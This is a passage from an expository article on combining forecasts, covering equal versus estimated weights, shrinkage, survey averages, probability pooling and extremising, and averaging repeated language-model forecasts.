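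Near the best weight, the MSE rises with the square of the distance from it, so halving the distance cuts the excess error to a quarter. Frazier and colleagues prove that, for combinations fitted in the usual way, the smallest difference in weights that the standard test can reliably detect shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size. Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes 16 times as many observations.

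This explains why many studies find no significant advantage for estimated weights, but it doesn't explain why the simple average had the lower measured error in 64% of Elliott's groups. It also suggests caution when either method wins by a small margin. Smith and Wallis re-examined an earlier study by Stock and Watson and concluded that the simple average's advantage there had "no practical significance".

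Frazier and colleagues trace the puzzle to fitting in two steps. Forecasters usually fit each model separately to be as accurate as possible, then estimate the weights. Given enough data, choosing the models' parameters and the weights together to make the combination accurate will generally beat an equally weighted combination of separately fitted models. When Frazier and colleagues did this for daily returns on the S&P 500, the puzzle disappeared. The method requires access to the models, so an economist who combines survey answers cannot use it. It also requires estimating more numbers at once, which is difficult with a short record.

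### Shrinking towards equal weights

A forecaster does not have to choose between estimated and equal weights. Shrinkage moves each estimated weight part of the way towards 1/M:

new weight = λ/M + (1 − λ) × estimated weight

With λ = 1 the weights are equal, and with λ = 0 they are the estimated ones. Let G be the amount by which equal weights raise the MSE above the optimum, and C the amount by which estimation raises it. If the estimated weights are right on average, the shrunken weights raise the MSE by

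λ²G + (1 − λ)²C

This is smallest when λ = C/(C + G). For example, with five forecasts, 40 quarters and a G of 5%, C is about 10%, so the best λ is two-thirds. The MSE is then 3.3% above the optimum, lower than with either set of weights alone. With 160 quarters, C falls to 2.5% and the best λ falls to one-third.

In practice the forecaster knows neither G nor C and has to choose λ from data or by judgement. Choosing λ is easier than estimating M − 1 weights, but the choice still matters. In Elliott and Liao's simulation, where only two of the seven forecasters should have received weight, a shrinkage rule gave an MSE of 1.69, barely better than the simple average (1.71) and clearly worse than estimated weights without shrinkage (1.60).

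Elliott proposed another compromise: computing the simple average of every subset of at least two forecasters and using the average with the lowest past MSE. Four forecasters give only 11 averages to compare. The table shows how often each method came first or last out of sample in his groups of three professional forecasters.

| Method | Best of the three | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated optimal weights | 28% | 59% |
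| Simple average | 45% | 29% |
| Best subset average | 27% | 12% |

The subset method was seldom the most accurate but also rarely the least accurate, which may matter more to a forecaster who wants to avoid a bad choice. On a similar principle, Qian and colleagues add the simple average to the pool of candidate forecasts, so that a method that learns from past errors can fall back on it.

### When estimated weights should win

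Estimated weights should do better when G is larger than (M − 1)/T. A long history and a small number of forecasts make (M − 1)/T smaller, while members of very unequal quality make G larger. This fits the earlier successes of learned weights on the many series of the M4 competition and on Ballarin and colleagues' very unequal networks. Estimating weights can also be worthwhile when some forecasts are near-copies of each other and the forecaster cannot identify and group them beforehand.

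Equal weights can beat estimated weights even with a long history of data. *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* examines a standard model of how much the Dow Jones share index fluctuates. The model combines three predictors, the previous day's fluctuations and their averages over the previous week and month, and normally sets the weights by least squares. A simple average of the three predictors gave much better forecasts at all horizons and in different periods. Four years of daily data contain about 1,000 observations, so by the formula, estimating a handful of coefficients would reduce accuracy by well under 1%. Something else must have made the least-squares weights poor, perhaps changes in the best weights or a few days of extreme turbulence that dominated the regression.

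Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, tested shrinkage on the US equity premium. They made one forecast from each of 13 predictors, such as dividends and interest rates, and combined the forecasts to predict returns one to 24 months ahead. They estimated the optimal weights on early data, chose λ on later data, and tested the result on data from January 2007 to August 2019.

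One month ahead, shrinkage beat using the historical average return as the forecast in every split of the data, with an MSE up to 5.4% lower. Equal weights and estimated optimal weights both did worse than the historical average. At three and six months, no method was consistently best. At 12 and 24 months, estimated optimal weights did best, especially those based on recent errors.

The one-month result fits the explanation from estimation error. Monthly returns are mostly noise, which makes 12 free weights hard to estimate, and the chosen λ was above 0.9 about two-thirds of the time in the split that Feng and colleagues examine most closely. But the first estimate of the weights in that split used only six months of errors, which is too few to determine 12 weights, so it is unsurprising that the method moved most of the way to equal weights.

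The long-horizon result also fits the theory, if two-year returns contain less noise relative to what the predictors can explain. However, the test period contains only about six separate 24-month periods, so a few unusual years, such as the 2008 financial crisis, could have decided the ranking. When Feng and colleagues extended the data to December 2024, shrinkage still ranked first at the one-month horizon, but the gains from forecasting returns at all became smaller.

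## The record of simple averages in macroeconomic forecasting

Economists have published and tested averages of macroeconomic forecasts for more than fifty years. The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the mean squared error of the forecasts in it, so the informative tests compare the average with simple statistical models and with other ways of weighting the same forecasts.

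### Early surveys and the first competition

Regular averages of US forecasts date from 1968, when the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began the quarterly survey that later became the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). In 1976 Robert Eggert started publishing another average, the Blue Chip consensus. According to Clemen, by the late 1980s forecasters generally regarded the Blue Chip consensus as one of the most accurate macroeconomic forecasts.

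In 1989 Clemen reviewed more than 200 works and called their results "virtually unanimous" in favour of combining forecasts. That verdict rests mostly on comparisons with individual forecasts, and some of the works he lists are less favourable to the simple average. In 1983 David Ahlers and Josef Lakonishok found that equal-weight averages from the Livingston survey, a long-running poll of US economists, left out information available at the time and did not improve on simple models. In 1985 Carson Agnew combined the Blue Chip forecasts using weights that were updated as the forecasters' records grew, and the result beat both the mean and the median.

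The organisers of the first M competition, in 1982, tested both a simple and a weighted average of forecasts. The weighted average did well against the individual methods, but not as well as the simple average. Robert Winkler pointed out that both averages performed well on most types of series. The combined forecasts came from statistical methods that extrapolate a series from its own past, so this is only indirect evidence about surveys, whose members also react to news and to each other.

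### Unstable indicators and stable averages

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, tested whether interest rates, share prices and other indicators help to predict growth and inflation. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 for the United States, Canada, Japan and four European countries, with up to 43 variables per country. They refitted each model every quarter on the data up to that point and compared its out-of-sample mean squared error with that of an autoregression, which uses only past values of the series being forecast.

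Some indicators helped a lot in some countries at some times, but an indicator that forecast well in one period often failed in the next. Economists usually choose indicators by testing whether they improve the fit to past data. Stock and Watson found that a significant result in such a test gave little or no information about whether the indicator would forecast reliably. Taking the median of the individual indicators' forecasts avoided the worst of these failures.

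The best-known example of an unstable indicator is the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. When a central bank tightens policy, short-term rates rise above long-term ones and the economy tends to slow down, so a negative spread can warn of a recession. This relationship depends on how the central bank behaves and which shocks hit the economy, and both change over time. Several researchers found that the US spread predicted growth less well after 1985. In 1989, one economist used it to predict an imminent recession, and another to predict slower but still positive growth up to the third quarter of 1990. The expansion ended in July 1990.

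Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, extended the work on growth to as many as 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors did worse on average than the autoregression, but combinations of those forecasts often beat it.

Forecasts that are mostly worse than a benchmark can beat it when averaged. Suppose an autoregression of growth has an MSE of 1.00, of which 0.20 is movement that other indicators could predict and 0.80 is noise. Each indicator's model captures half of every predictable movement, and the half it misses contributes 0.5² × 0.20 = 0.05 to its MSE. Because the indicator's relationship with growth keeps changing, the model also adds its own error, with a variance of 0.30. Each model therefore has an MSE of 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 1.15, which is worse than the autoregression. If the models' own errors are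 uncorrelated, averaging 20 models reduces the variance of that error to 0.30 / 20 = 0.015 and the MSE to 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.015 = 0.865.

The average is stable for the same reason. If the term spread stops predicting well, only one forecast in twenty gets worse. This protection disappears when many indicators fail at once, for example when they are all interest rates and the central bank changes its policy.

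Stock and Watson found that the most successful combinations, such as the mean, were those that responded least to the indicators' recent accuracy. They found this hard to explain, because weights that follow recent accuracy ought to do well if the indicators' accuracy changes over time. One possible explanation is that the changes are unpredictable, so an indicator's recent success is a poor guide to its next forecast. Adaptive weights can beat the average where differences in quality last longer, as among Ballarin and colleagues' random networks.

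### Averages of small models in real time

*Averaging Forecasts from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities* (Clark and McCracken, 2007) tested vector autoregressions (VARs), which central banks commonly use for forecasting, on the data that forecasters had in each quarter from 1970 to 2005. GDP figures change for years after their first publication, so using today's figures would have given the models information that nobody had at the time. A VAR has one equation for each variable, which predicts that variable from the recent past of all of them. The VARs in this study had three variables: output, inflation and a short-term interest rate. With four quarters of history for each, every equation has 13 coefficients.

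They knew that such models tend to break down when the economy changes, but not which remedy works best. So they tried many, such as fitting the model only to recent years, letting the coefficients drift, or pulling them towards preset values. This gave 50 forecasts for each set of three variables, including some from one-variable models. They forecast up to two years ahead and combined the 50 forecasts in many ways.

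The simplest averages were consistently among the best methods across all variables and horizons. Equal weights on all 50 forecasts did well, and so did an average of two forecasts, one from a one-variable model and one from a VAR. The second result agrees with their work on nested models, where averaging a small model with a larger one improved inflation forecasts. Some individual models, mainly those with coefficients pulled towards preset values, occasionally had larger gains than any average, but their gains were less consistent.

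Regression-based weights were among the worst in Clark and McCracken's test, and its design made that likely. For the start of the test period, 1970, they had 17 past forecasts from which to estimate 50 weights. A version that used only the latest ten years never had more than 40 past forecasts. Regressions can't determine that many weights from so few outcomes without strong shrinkage. The result is good evidence that an economist with many similar models should average them, but weaker evidence against estimating weights for a handful of models.

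### The ECB survey

The European Central Bank (ECB) has surveyed professional forecasters about the euro area every quarter since 1999. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) tested whether other ways of combining these forecasts could beat their simple average. The alternatives were trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares estimates of the optimal weights, shrinkage towards prior weights, and principal components, which condense many forecasts into a few common movements.

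Only a few of the schemes beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. However, someone who tries many schemes will probably find one that looks good by luck. If 20 schemes were no better than the average and their results were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one would pass a test with a 5% error rate. Genre and colleagues therefore applied White's reality check, which estimates how large the best scheme's advantage would be by chance if none were truly better. They concluded that nobody should assume the improvements would last.

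In an earlier version of the study, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*, Kenny, Genre and colleagues (2010) reported that the improvement for inflation appeared significant even after a correction for the number of schemes. They became more cautious within three years, which suggests that the result for inflation was fragile.

### Dropping most forecasters

Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, used the same survey to test a method that discards some forecasters and averages the rest. They took the 23 forecasters who answered most often between 1999 and 2016, filled in their missing answers, and combined their forecasts of growth one year ahead. For each new forecast, they estimated weights from at most the previous 20 quarters, so they had more weights than observations and could not use ordinary regression.

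Their starting point was the LASSO, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. When the coefficients are forecast weights, this has a drawback. A strong penalty pulls every weight towards zero, so the combined forecast itself approaches zero growth. Diebold and Shin wanted to drop some forecasters but pull the others towards equal weights. For weights βᵢ, their "partially egalitarian LASSO" minimises

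sum of squared errors + λ₁ Σ|βᵢ| + λ₂ Σ|βᵢ − 1/p|

where p is the number of forecasters with a weight other than zero. The first penalty removes forecasters and the second pulls the survivors towards equality. Because this is difficult to minimise directly, they worked in two steps, using an ordinary LASSO to choose the forecasters and then shrinking the survivors' weights.

They first tried 200 values of the penalty and kept the one that gave the most accurate forecasts over the test period, to see how well the method could do with hindsight. The best solution kept about three forecasters at a time and weighted them equally. When they instead kept all 23 and only shrank the weights towards equality, the best penalty was so strong that it produced the simple average.

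They then looked for rules that a forecaster could have followed at the time. One rule was to calculate the past accuracy of every average of up to six forecasters (145,498 averages) and use the most accurate one for the next forecast. The table shows the results over 65 quarters. The p-value is the probability that a rule would beat the simple average by at least the observed margin if the two were equally accurate.

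| Method | What needed hindsight | RMSE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of all 23 | Nothing | 1.50 | – |
| Best single forecaster | The choice of forecaster | 1.40 | 0.27 |
| Partially egalitarian LASSO | The penalty | 1.40 | 0.15 |
| Best average over the last 20 quarters | Nothing | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| Best average over the last 2 quarters | The two-quarter window | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| Best average, window also chosen from past data | Nothing | 1.38 | 0.11 |

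The LASSO's 7% advantage therefore depended on a penalty that nobody could have chosen in advance. The rule in the last row is more impressive because it reduced the error by 8% and chose both the forecasters and the window from past data. However, Diebold and Shin measured all errors, including those used to make that choice, against growth figures published in 2018. A forecaster in 2009 would have had to use early figures that the statistical office later revised. Diebold and Shin also developed these rules after seeing which solution worked best on the same data.

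No rule usable without hindsight was significantly better than the simple average at the 10% level. The sample is small for such a test, because quarterly observations of year-long growth overlap heavily and the 65 quarters contain only about 16 separate years. The rule in the last row used 1.4 forecasters on average and looked back about two quarters. Like Follow-the-Leader in the study of random networks, it mostly chose whoever had done best recently, so its success is little evidence for a better way of averaging.

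### Past accuracy and current disagreement

Most weighting schemes look only at past errors, while trimmed means and medians look only at how the current forecasts are spread. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, use both. In the simplest version of their method, the weights minimise

Σ wᵢ² (fᵢ − a)² + λ × (distance of the weights from those based on past accuracy)

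where fᵢ is a forecast and a is the simple average. The first term reduces the weight of forecasts far from the average. Suppose three economists forecast growth of 2.0%, 2.2% and 3.0%. Their average is 2.4%, and with λ at zero their weights are 18%, 73% and 8%, which gives a combined forecast of 2.23%, close to the median. A larger λ moves the weights towards the economists' past records, so the third economist counts for more if earlier forecasts from that person were accurate.

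They tested the average of six versions of the method on the US SPF from 2000 to mid-2025. The table gives RMSEs, each divided by the RMSE of a naive forecast before 1996. "Past accuracy only" weights each forecaster by the inverse of their past squared errors, and "regression" estimates the weights with a penalty but no other constraint.

| Forecast | Simple average | Past accuracy only | Regression | Su and colleagues |
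|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, current quarter | 0.600 | 0.612 | 1.515 | 0.566 |
| GDP growth, next quarter | 1.597 | 1.591 | 2.257 | 1.541 |
| Change in unemployment, current quarter | 0.814 | 0.786 | 3.372 | 0.751 |
| Change in unemployment, next quarter | 2.713 | 2.594 | 2.521 | 2.574 |
| Consumer price inflation, current quarter | 0.761 | 0.815 | 1.200 | 0.715 |
| Consumer price inflation, next quarter | 1.197 | 1.217 | 1.598 | 1.194 |

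The regression did worse than the simple average in five of the six rows, and far worse for current-quarter unemployment.

Su and colleagues reduced error relative to the simple average by 4.1% for growth, 5.7% for unemployment and 2.5% for inflation, averaged over the two horizons. Most of the gain for inflation came from the current quarter. Trimmed means had errors within 1% of the simple average's for all three variables. Weights based on past accuracy alone achieved most of the improvement for unemployment but did worse than the simple average for inflation.

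Su and colleagues chose λ separately for each quarter, using only the 16 quarters before it, so this part of the tuning needed no hindsight. For next-quarter forecasts, however, their description seems to include among those 16 the quarter in which the forecasters answered, whose outcome nobody knew yet. The current-quarter results do not have this problem, and their gains were larger, at 6% to 8%.

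The method also risks underweighting the first forecaster to see a recession coming, because it gives less weight to people who disagree with the majority. A 25-year average can hide this risk. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an outlying forecaster may have valuable private information, and they rely on past accuracy to keep such forecasters from being underweighted. That helps only if the person who sees the next recession coming has also been accurate in recent quarters.

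### Adding to the average

*Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adjusts the simple average only where past data support a change. The combined forecast is the average plus a weighted sum of the individual forecasts' deviations from it. One version uses boosting, which repeatedly finds the deviation that would most reduce past errors and adds a tiny amount of it to the combined forecast.

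They forecast each of five monthly US series separately with each of 119 predictors, then tested combinations of those forecasts on the last ten years of data, which end in December 2019. The table gives each combination's MSE as a fraction of the simple average's.

| Series | Autoregression, 1 month | Regression on all forecasts, 1 month | Boosting, 1 month | Boosting, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
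| Personal income | 1.103 | 1.631 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Consumer prices | 1.131 | 2.064 | 0.883 | 1.005 |
| Consumption prices | 1.206 | 1.516 | 0.866 | 1.014 |
| Industrial production | 1.220 | 1.539 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| Unemployment | 0.961 | 1.175 | 0.877 | 0.948 |

The simple average beat the autoregression on four of the five series, which agrees with Stock and Watson's results. Boosting reduced the average's MSE by 12% to 13% for unemployment and the two price indices at one month ahead, but the gains for prices had disappeared at three months ahead.

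Lee and Lee fixed the size and number of boosting steps at standard values, so a forecaster could have used the same settings. But they report four versions of their method, and a forecaster would have had to choose among them. The LASSO version did worse than the simple average for personal income at every horizon and for consumer prices at two and three months. Lee and Lee had 480 months of past forecasts for estimating the weights, far more than any survey of forecasters offers, and their test period excludes both the 2008 crisis and the pandemic.

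### Correcting persistent errors

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the average for its own past errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* revisits Bates and Granger's airline forecasts for 1953, where the average of two methods had an MSE of 150, compared with 188 for the better method alone. The average's errors tended to persist from one month to the next, with a correlation of about 0.54. Adding half of each month's error to the next forecast reduced the MSE to 103.

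The gain depends on how persistent the errors are. If consecutive errors have a correlation of ρ and the forecaster adds a fraction γ of the last error, the MSE is multiplied by about

1 + γ² − 2γρ

When ρ and γ are both 0.5, this is 0.75, so the correction lowers the RMSE by 13%. If the errors are uncorrelated, the same correction raises the RMSE by 12%.

Adding half of the previous error to next-quarter forecasts in the US SPF from 1969 to 2025, leaving out 2020 to 2022, lowered the RMSE by about 15% for GDP growth and 14% for unemployment, but forecasters could not have made this correction at the time. When they forecast the third quarter in mid-May, the second quarter has not ended, so they don't yet know its error. They could use their own current estimate for the second quarter in place of the outcome, or use the error for the first quarter, whose outcome they know. The table gives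 RMSEs as a fraction of the uncorrected average's, always adding half of the error.

| Variable and period | Previous error, not yet known | Estimate of that error | Latest known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1969–2025 without 2020–2022** | | | |
| GDP growth | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices (from 1981) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
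| **2022 to mid-2025** | | | |
| GDP growth | 0.83 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Unemployment | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Industrial production | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.71 |
| Consumer prices | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Correcting for the latest known error made every forecast worse except the recent ones for consumer prices. Correcting for a smaller fraction of the error did less harm but hardly helped. Overlapping news probably explains much of the difference between the columns. A forecast of the second quarter made in mid-February and a forecast of the third quarter made in mid-May both leave out what happens between mid-May and the end of June. Their errors would be correlated even if every forecaster had used all the available information, and nobody can use that correlation in May.

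### Errors that all forecasters share

When something happens that no forecaster expected, averaging removes almost none of the error. Suppose a survey's growth forecasts average 2% and have a variance of 0.25, which is the spread term in the Krogh-Vedelsby identity. If growth turns out to be −8%, the individual forecasts have a mean squared error of 100.25, and averaging removes only 0.25 of it.

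The 2020 pandemic was such a case. US forecasters answered the first survey that year by mid-February, before the March lockdowns, so their second-quarter forecasts could not account for the lockdowns. By the next survey, in May, they had seen the first job losses. This timing is probably the main reason the simple average's scaled error for unemployment in Su and colleagues' results was 0.81 for the current quarter but 2.71 for the next. Different weights would not have helped much, since all eight methods that Su and colleagues compared had next-quarter errors between 2.52 and 2.71.

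Such quarters can also change which method looks best. In the SPF, adding half of the previous error to the unemployment forecast lowered the RMSE by 14% when 2020 to 2022 were excluded and raised it by 16% when they were included. Su and colleagues' sample for growth and unemployment also includes the pandemic, so a few quarters may account for a large part of their gains.

The evidence on the 2008 crisis is less direct. In Diebold and Shin's study, the LASSO selected three forecasters for long stretches immediately after the recession. One of them had the second-largest error of all 23 over the full period. Some forecasters evidently did relatively well in the crisis without being good in general. The LASSO could identify them only from errors made during the crisis, too late to improve forecasts of the downturn.

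After the pandemic, from 2022 to mid-2025, adding half of the latest known error to the average inflation forecast would have reduced its RMSE by 11%, which suggests that the average kept missing in the same direction for several quarters. A forecaster relying on past data would not have made this correction, because inflation errors had previously shown little persistence. When *Corrected Forecast Combinations* estimated the fraction from past data, the corrected forecasts for those years were 10% worse than the uncorrected average.

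Averaging may make a consensus slow to respond to news. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* cites work by Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who found that average forecasts adjust too little to news, and by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, who found that individual forecasters typically react too much. Both can be true if forecasters learn different things. In the earlier example of exports and spending, each forecaster responded fully to one piece of news, but the average contained only half of each response.

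### Changing membership

Surveys also lose and gain members, which makes past accuracy harder to use. Su and colleagues tested weights based on past accuracy in two settings. On Walmart sales, where the same 15 competition teams forecast every series, these weights beat the simple average by about 1%, and a version that also allowed for correlated errors beat it by 2.3%. On the SPF, methods that used only past accuracy did worse than the simple average in eight of nine comparisons. Su and colleagues suggest that the changing membership is the reason. This is plausible, but sales and the economy differ in many other ways.

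Researchers often avoid the problem by keeping only regular respondents. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* did this in a test on unemployment before the pandemic, using six forecasters who had answered at least 70 of 80 surveys. The simple average beat five of them and practically tied with the sixth. Combining the forecasts with estimated optimal weights gave an MSE 3% higher than the simple average's. Correcting each forecaster separately before averaging gave an MSE 21% higher, probably because it required many more estimates.

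Another solution is to adjust the average as a whole. Diebold and Shin describe a method by Carlos Capistrán and Allan Timmermann that regresses past outcomes on a constant and the average forecast. This requires only two coefficients, however many people answer, and no individual forecasting records. It assumes that the average is comparable over time, which it may not be if the membership changes. If five of 20 forecasters usually predict 2.5% growth and the other 15 predict 2.0%, the average is 2.125%. If those five leave, the average falls to 2.0% even though nobody has changed their forecast. To tell whether the outlook has worsened, an economist can compare the answers of people who responded to both surveys.

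## Averaging probabilities, including those from language models

Forecasters often give probabilities instead of predicting a single outcome. They may give a 30% chance of a recession, or spread 100% across possible inflation rates. The usual way to combine such forecasts is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities.

### The linear pool

If three economists put the chance of a recession at 10%, 20% and 60%, their equally weighted pool is 30%. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because the Brier score is a squared error, the Krogh-Vedelsby identity applies to it. If no recession comes, the economists' mean score is 0.137, the spread of their probabilities is 0.047, and the pool's score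 is the difference, 0.090.

For a quantity such as growth, the pool averages the probabilities that the forecasters give to each possible range. Its mean is the average of their means. To find its variance, imagine drawing a growth rate from the pool in two steps: pick a forecaster at random, then draw from that forecaster's distribution. The law of total variance gives

variance of the pool = mean of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

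Disagreement among the members always makes the pooled forecast wider than the members' forecasts are on average. Whether this improves the forecast depends on how well calibrated the members are.

### What a deep ensemble's spread leaves out

Deep ensembles use the same formula. The second term, the variance of the networks' means, measures how much the forecast depends on the seed. It leaves out the errors that all the networks share, which come from their bias and the data variance.

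In the earlier example, where the noise was 4, five networks have an expected spread of 2.4, and their average has an MSE of 7.6. Even if every network estimates the noise correctly, the pool's variance is 4 + 2.4 = 6.4, which is too small to match that MSE. Networks that fit their training data very closely also tend to underestimate the noise, which makes the pool's variance even smaller.

The gap is much larger for anyone who uses the spread alone as a margin of error. In Sitaula and Opitz's test on the S&P 500, a typical network's forecast was about 5 index points from the ensemble's average, and the average missed the index by about 54 points.

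### Why pooling calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In 2010 the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated if the forecasts differ. The pool is underconfident, meaning its probabilities are too close to the event's overall frequency.

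Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so each piece of evidence multiplied the even starting odds by 7/3. If the pieces are independent, the combined odds are 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%, whereas the average of the two forecasts is 70%. Independent here means that, once you know whether the event happens, knowing one person's evidence doesn't help you predict the other's.

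The table covers every case, assuming that each person's evidence points the right way 70% of the time.

| Their forecasts | How often this occurs | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 70% | 29% | 70% | 84% |
| One 70%, one 30% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 30% | 29% | 30% | 16% |

Both people are calibrated, but their average is not. The average is still more accurate than either person, with an expected Brier score of 0.193 compared with 0.210. The correct combination would score 0.181. Averaging weakens the effect of each separate piece of evidence, as in the example of exports and spending.

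The general proof is short. Let pᵢ be a member's probability, q the average and y the outcome. Whenever a calibrated member says pᵢ, the outcome averages pᵢ, so over many events the mean of pᵢy equals the mean of pᵢ². Averaging over members, the mean of qy equals the members' mean of pᵢ², which exceeds the mean of q² by the spread. Therefore

mean of q(y − q) = mean spread

Calibrated members are right on average, so y − q has a mean of zero. By the equation, events then happen more often than the pool predicts when q is high, and less often when q is low. A regression of outcomes on a calibrated forecast has a slope of 1. For the pool, the slope exceeds 1 by the mean spread divided by the variance of q, which makes it 1.72 in the example. The pool is therefore more underconfident when its calibrated members disagree more.

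### Extremising and when it harms

Extremising corrects this by moving the average away from 50%. A common method multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a number d greater than 1:

log(new odds) = d × log(odds of the average)

With d = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%, which is the right answer for the two people with independent evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) uses d = √3 for its language-model forecasts, which turns 70% into 81%. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed that value of d in 2022.

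The best d depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If the two people had read the same article, 70% would already be correct, and moving it to 81% would raise the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.223. Extremising also worsens forecasts that are already overconfident, and it moves any forecast on the wrong side of 50% further from the outcome.

Extremising can also move the average in the wrong direction when the starting probability isn't 50%. Suppose two people start at 20%, the usual frequency of some event, and independent evidence moves each of them to 40%. The combined evidence supports 64%, but extremising with √3 lowers the average to 33% because 40% is below 50%. The correct adjustment moves the average away from the starting probability.

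### Averaging quantiles instead

For a quantity such as inflation, a forecaster can average quantiles instead of probabilities. A quantile is the value that the outcome has a given chance of falling below. If one economist's 10% quantile is 1.0% and another's is 1.6%, the averaged 10% quantile is 1.3%. Repeating this for every percentage gives a complete distribution.

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, compare quantile averaging with the linear pool on two normal distributions with means of −0.15 and 0.15 and standard deviations of 0.1. Averaging the quantiles gives a normal distribution centred on zero with the same standard deviation. The linear pool is also centred on zero, but it has two peaks and a standard deviation of 0.18. The pool is better for a user who believes that one forecaster is right and the other wrong, because the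 quantile average has its highest density at zero, a value neither forecaster considered likely.

A quantile average never has a larger variance than the equally weighted pool. This helps if the members are calibrated, because the pool is then too wide. If the members are overconfident, their quantile average is probably overconfident as well.

Tests on real forecasts have given mixed results, as one would expect if some groups of forecasters are overconfident and others aren't. In Taylor and Meng's summary, Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues found quantile averaging better for surveys of professional macroeconomic forecasters, and Fabio Busetti found the same for quarterly growth and inflation when the weights were based on past scores. Roger Cooke and others found the linear pool noticeably more accurate for experts' judgements in many fields. For electricity prices, some studies have favoured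 quantile averaging and others the linear pool.

On a graph of cumulative probabilities, the linear pool averages the forecasters' curves vertically, and quantile averaging averages them horizontally. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise that averages the curves along a slanted line, with the angle chosen from past data. The mean is the same at every angle, so the choice affects only the stated uncertainty. The method requires one estimate, far fewer than a full set of weights would.

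### Inflation densities in the ECB survey

The ECB's survey asks forecasters to divide 100% among ranges of future inflation. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2022), in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, used these answers to test weighted linear pools, which are weighted averages of the forecasters' probabilities. They measured accuracy partly by the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the range that occurred, so lower scores are better. If two forecasters gave that range 5% and 25%, their scores are 3.00 and 1.39, with a mean of 2.19, but their equally weighted pool gives it 15% and scores 1.90. The logarithm penalises very low probabilities heavily, and pooling raises a very low probability when another forecaster's is higher.

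Weights on probability forecasts need tighter constraints than weights on single numbers. A negative weight can produce a negative probability, and without a fixed sum the log score could improve without limit just by raising the weights. Diebold and colleagues therefore required weights of at least zero that sum to one. They then added a penalty for distance from equal weights. One version minimises

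−Σ log(pooled probability of the outcome) + λ Σ(wᵢ − 1/K)²

where K is the number of forecasters and the first sum runs over past quarters. A large λ gives nearly equal weights.

The resulting pools beat every individual inflation forecaster, even the best in hindsight. The identity doesn't guarantee a result this strong, but the result alone doesn't show that the fitted weights were worth estimating. Diebold and colleagues also found that from the Great Recession of 2008–09 onward, the best penalties tended to correct overconfidence by moving probability from the centre of the distribution to the tails.

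So the extra width of a linear pool was useful here, though it is a fault when the members are calibrated. Lichtendahl and colleagues' evidence for quantile averaging also came from surveys of macroeconomic forecasters, so the best method may depend on the survey and the period. An economist can check this by counting how often past outcomes fell outside the pool's high-probability ranges.

### Repeated answers from one language model

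Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also forecast events. A program gives the model a question, such as whether the chat company Discord will announce plans for a stock-market listing by a certain date. It usually lets the model search the news, then asks for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares such models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a benchmark the institute runs.

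A language model asked the same question twice often gives two different probabilities, because it chooses its words partly at random and may find different articles. Averaging the answers reduces this variation but not the errors that come from the model's training, which all the answers share. The networks in a deep ensemble are trained separately, so some of their training errors can differ.

Alur and colleagues at a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater measured the gain from averaging with their system, the AIA Forecaster. It forecasts each question ten times, choosing its searches separately each time. The table gives Brier scores on a set of ForecastBench questions.

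| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One of the ten forecasts, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Language model picks the best forecast | 0.1191 |
| Language model weighs the forecasts | 0.1168 |
| Language model searches again to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Simple average, extremised with d = √3 | 0.1076 |

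Averaging lowered the score by 0.0042, or 3.6%. By the Krogh-Vedelsby identity, this implies that the forecasts were typically six or seven percentage points from their average. The mean, median and trimmed mean were practically equal. In a second comparison on the same questions, single forecasts scored 0.1199 instead of 0.1182, presumably because the random selection picked different runs. That difference is 40% of the gain from averaging, so researchers can easily misjudge a system if they test it with one run per question.

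Additional runs soon make little difference. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events, the score fell sharply as the number of forecasts averaged rose from one to five, but only a little more from five to 15. This matches the formula, in which ten runs achieve 90% of the possible reduction. On the ForecastBench questions, an unlimited number of runs would have lowered the score by only about another 0.0005.

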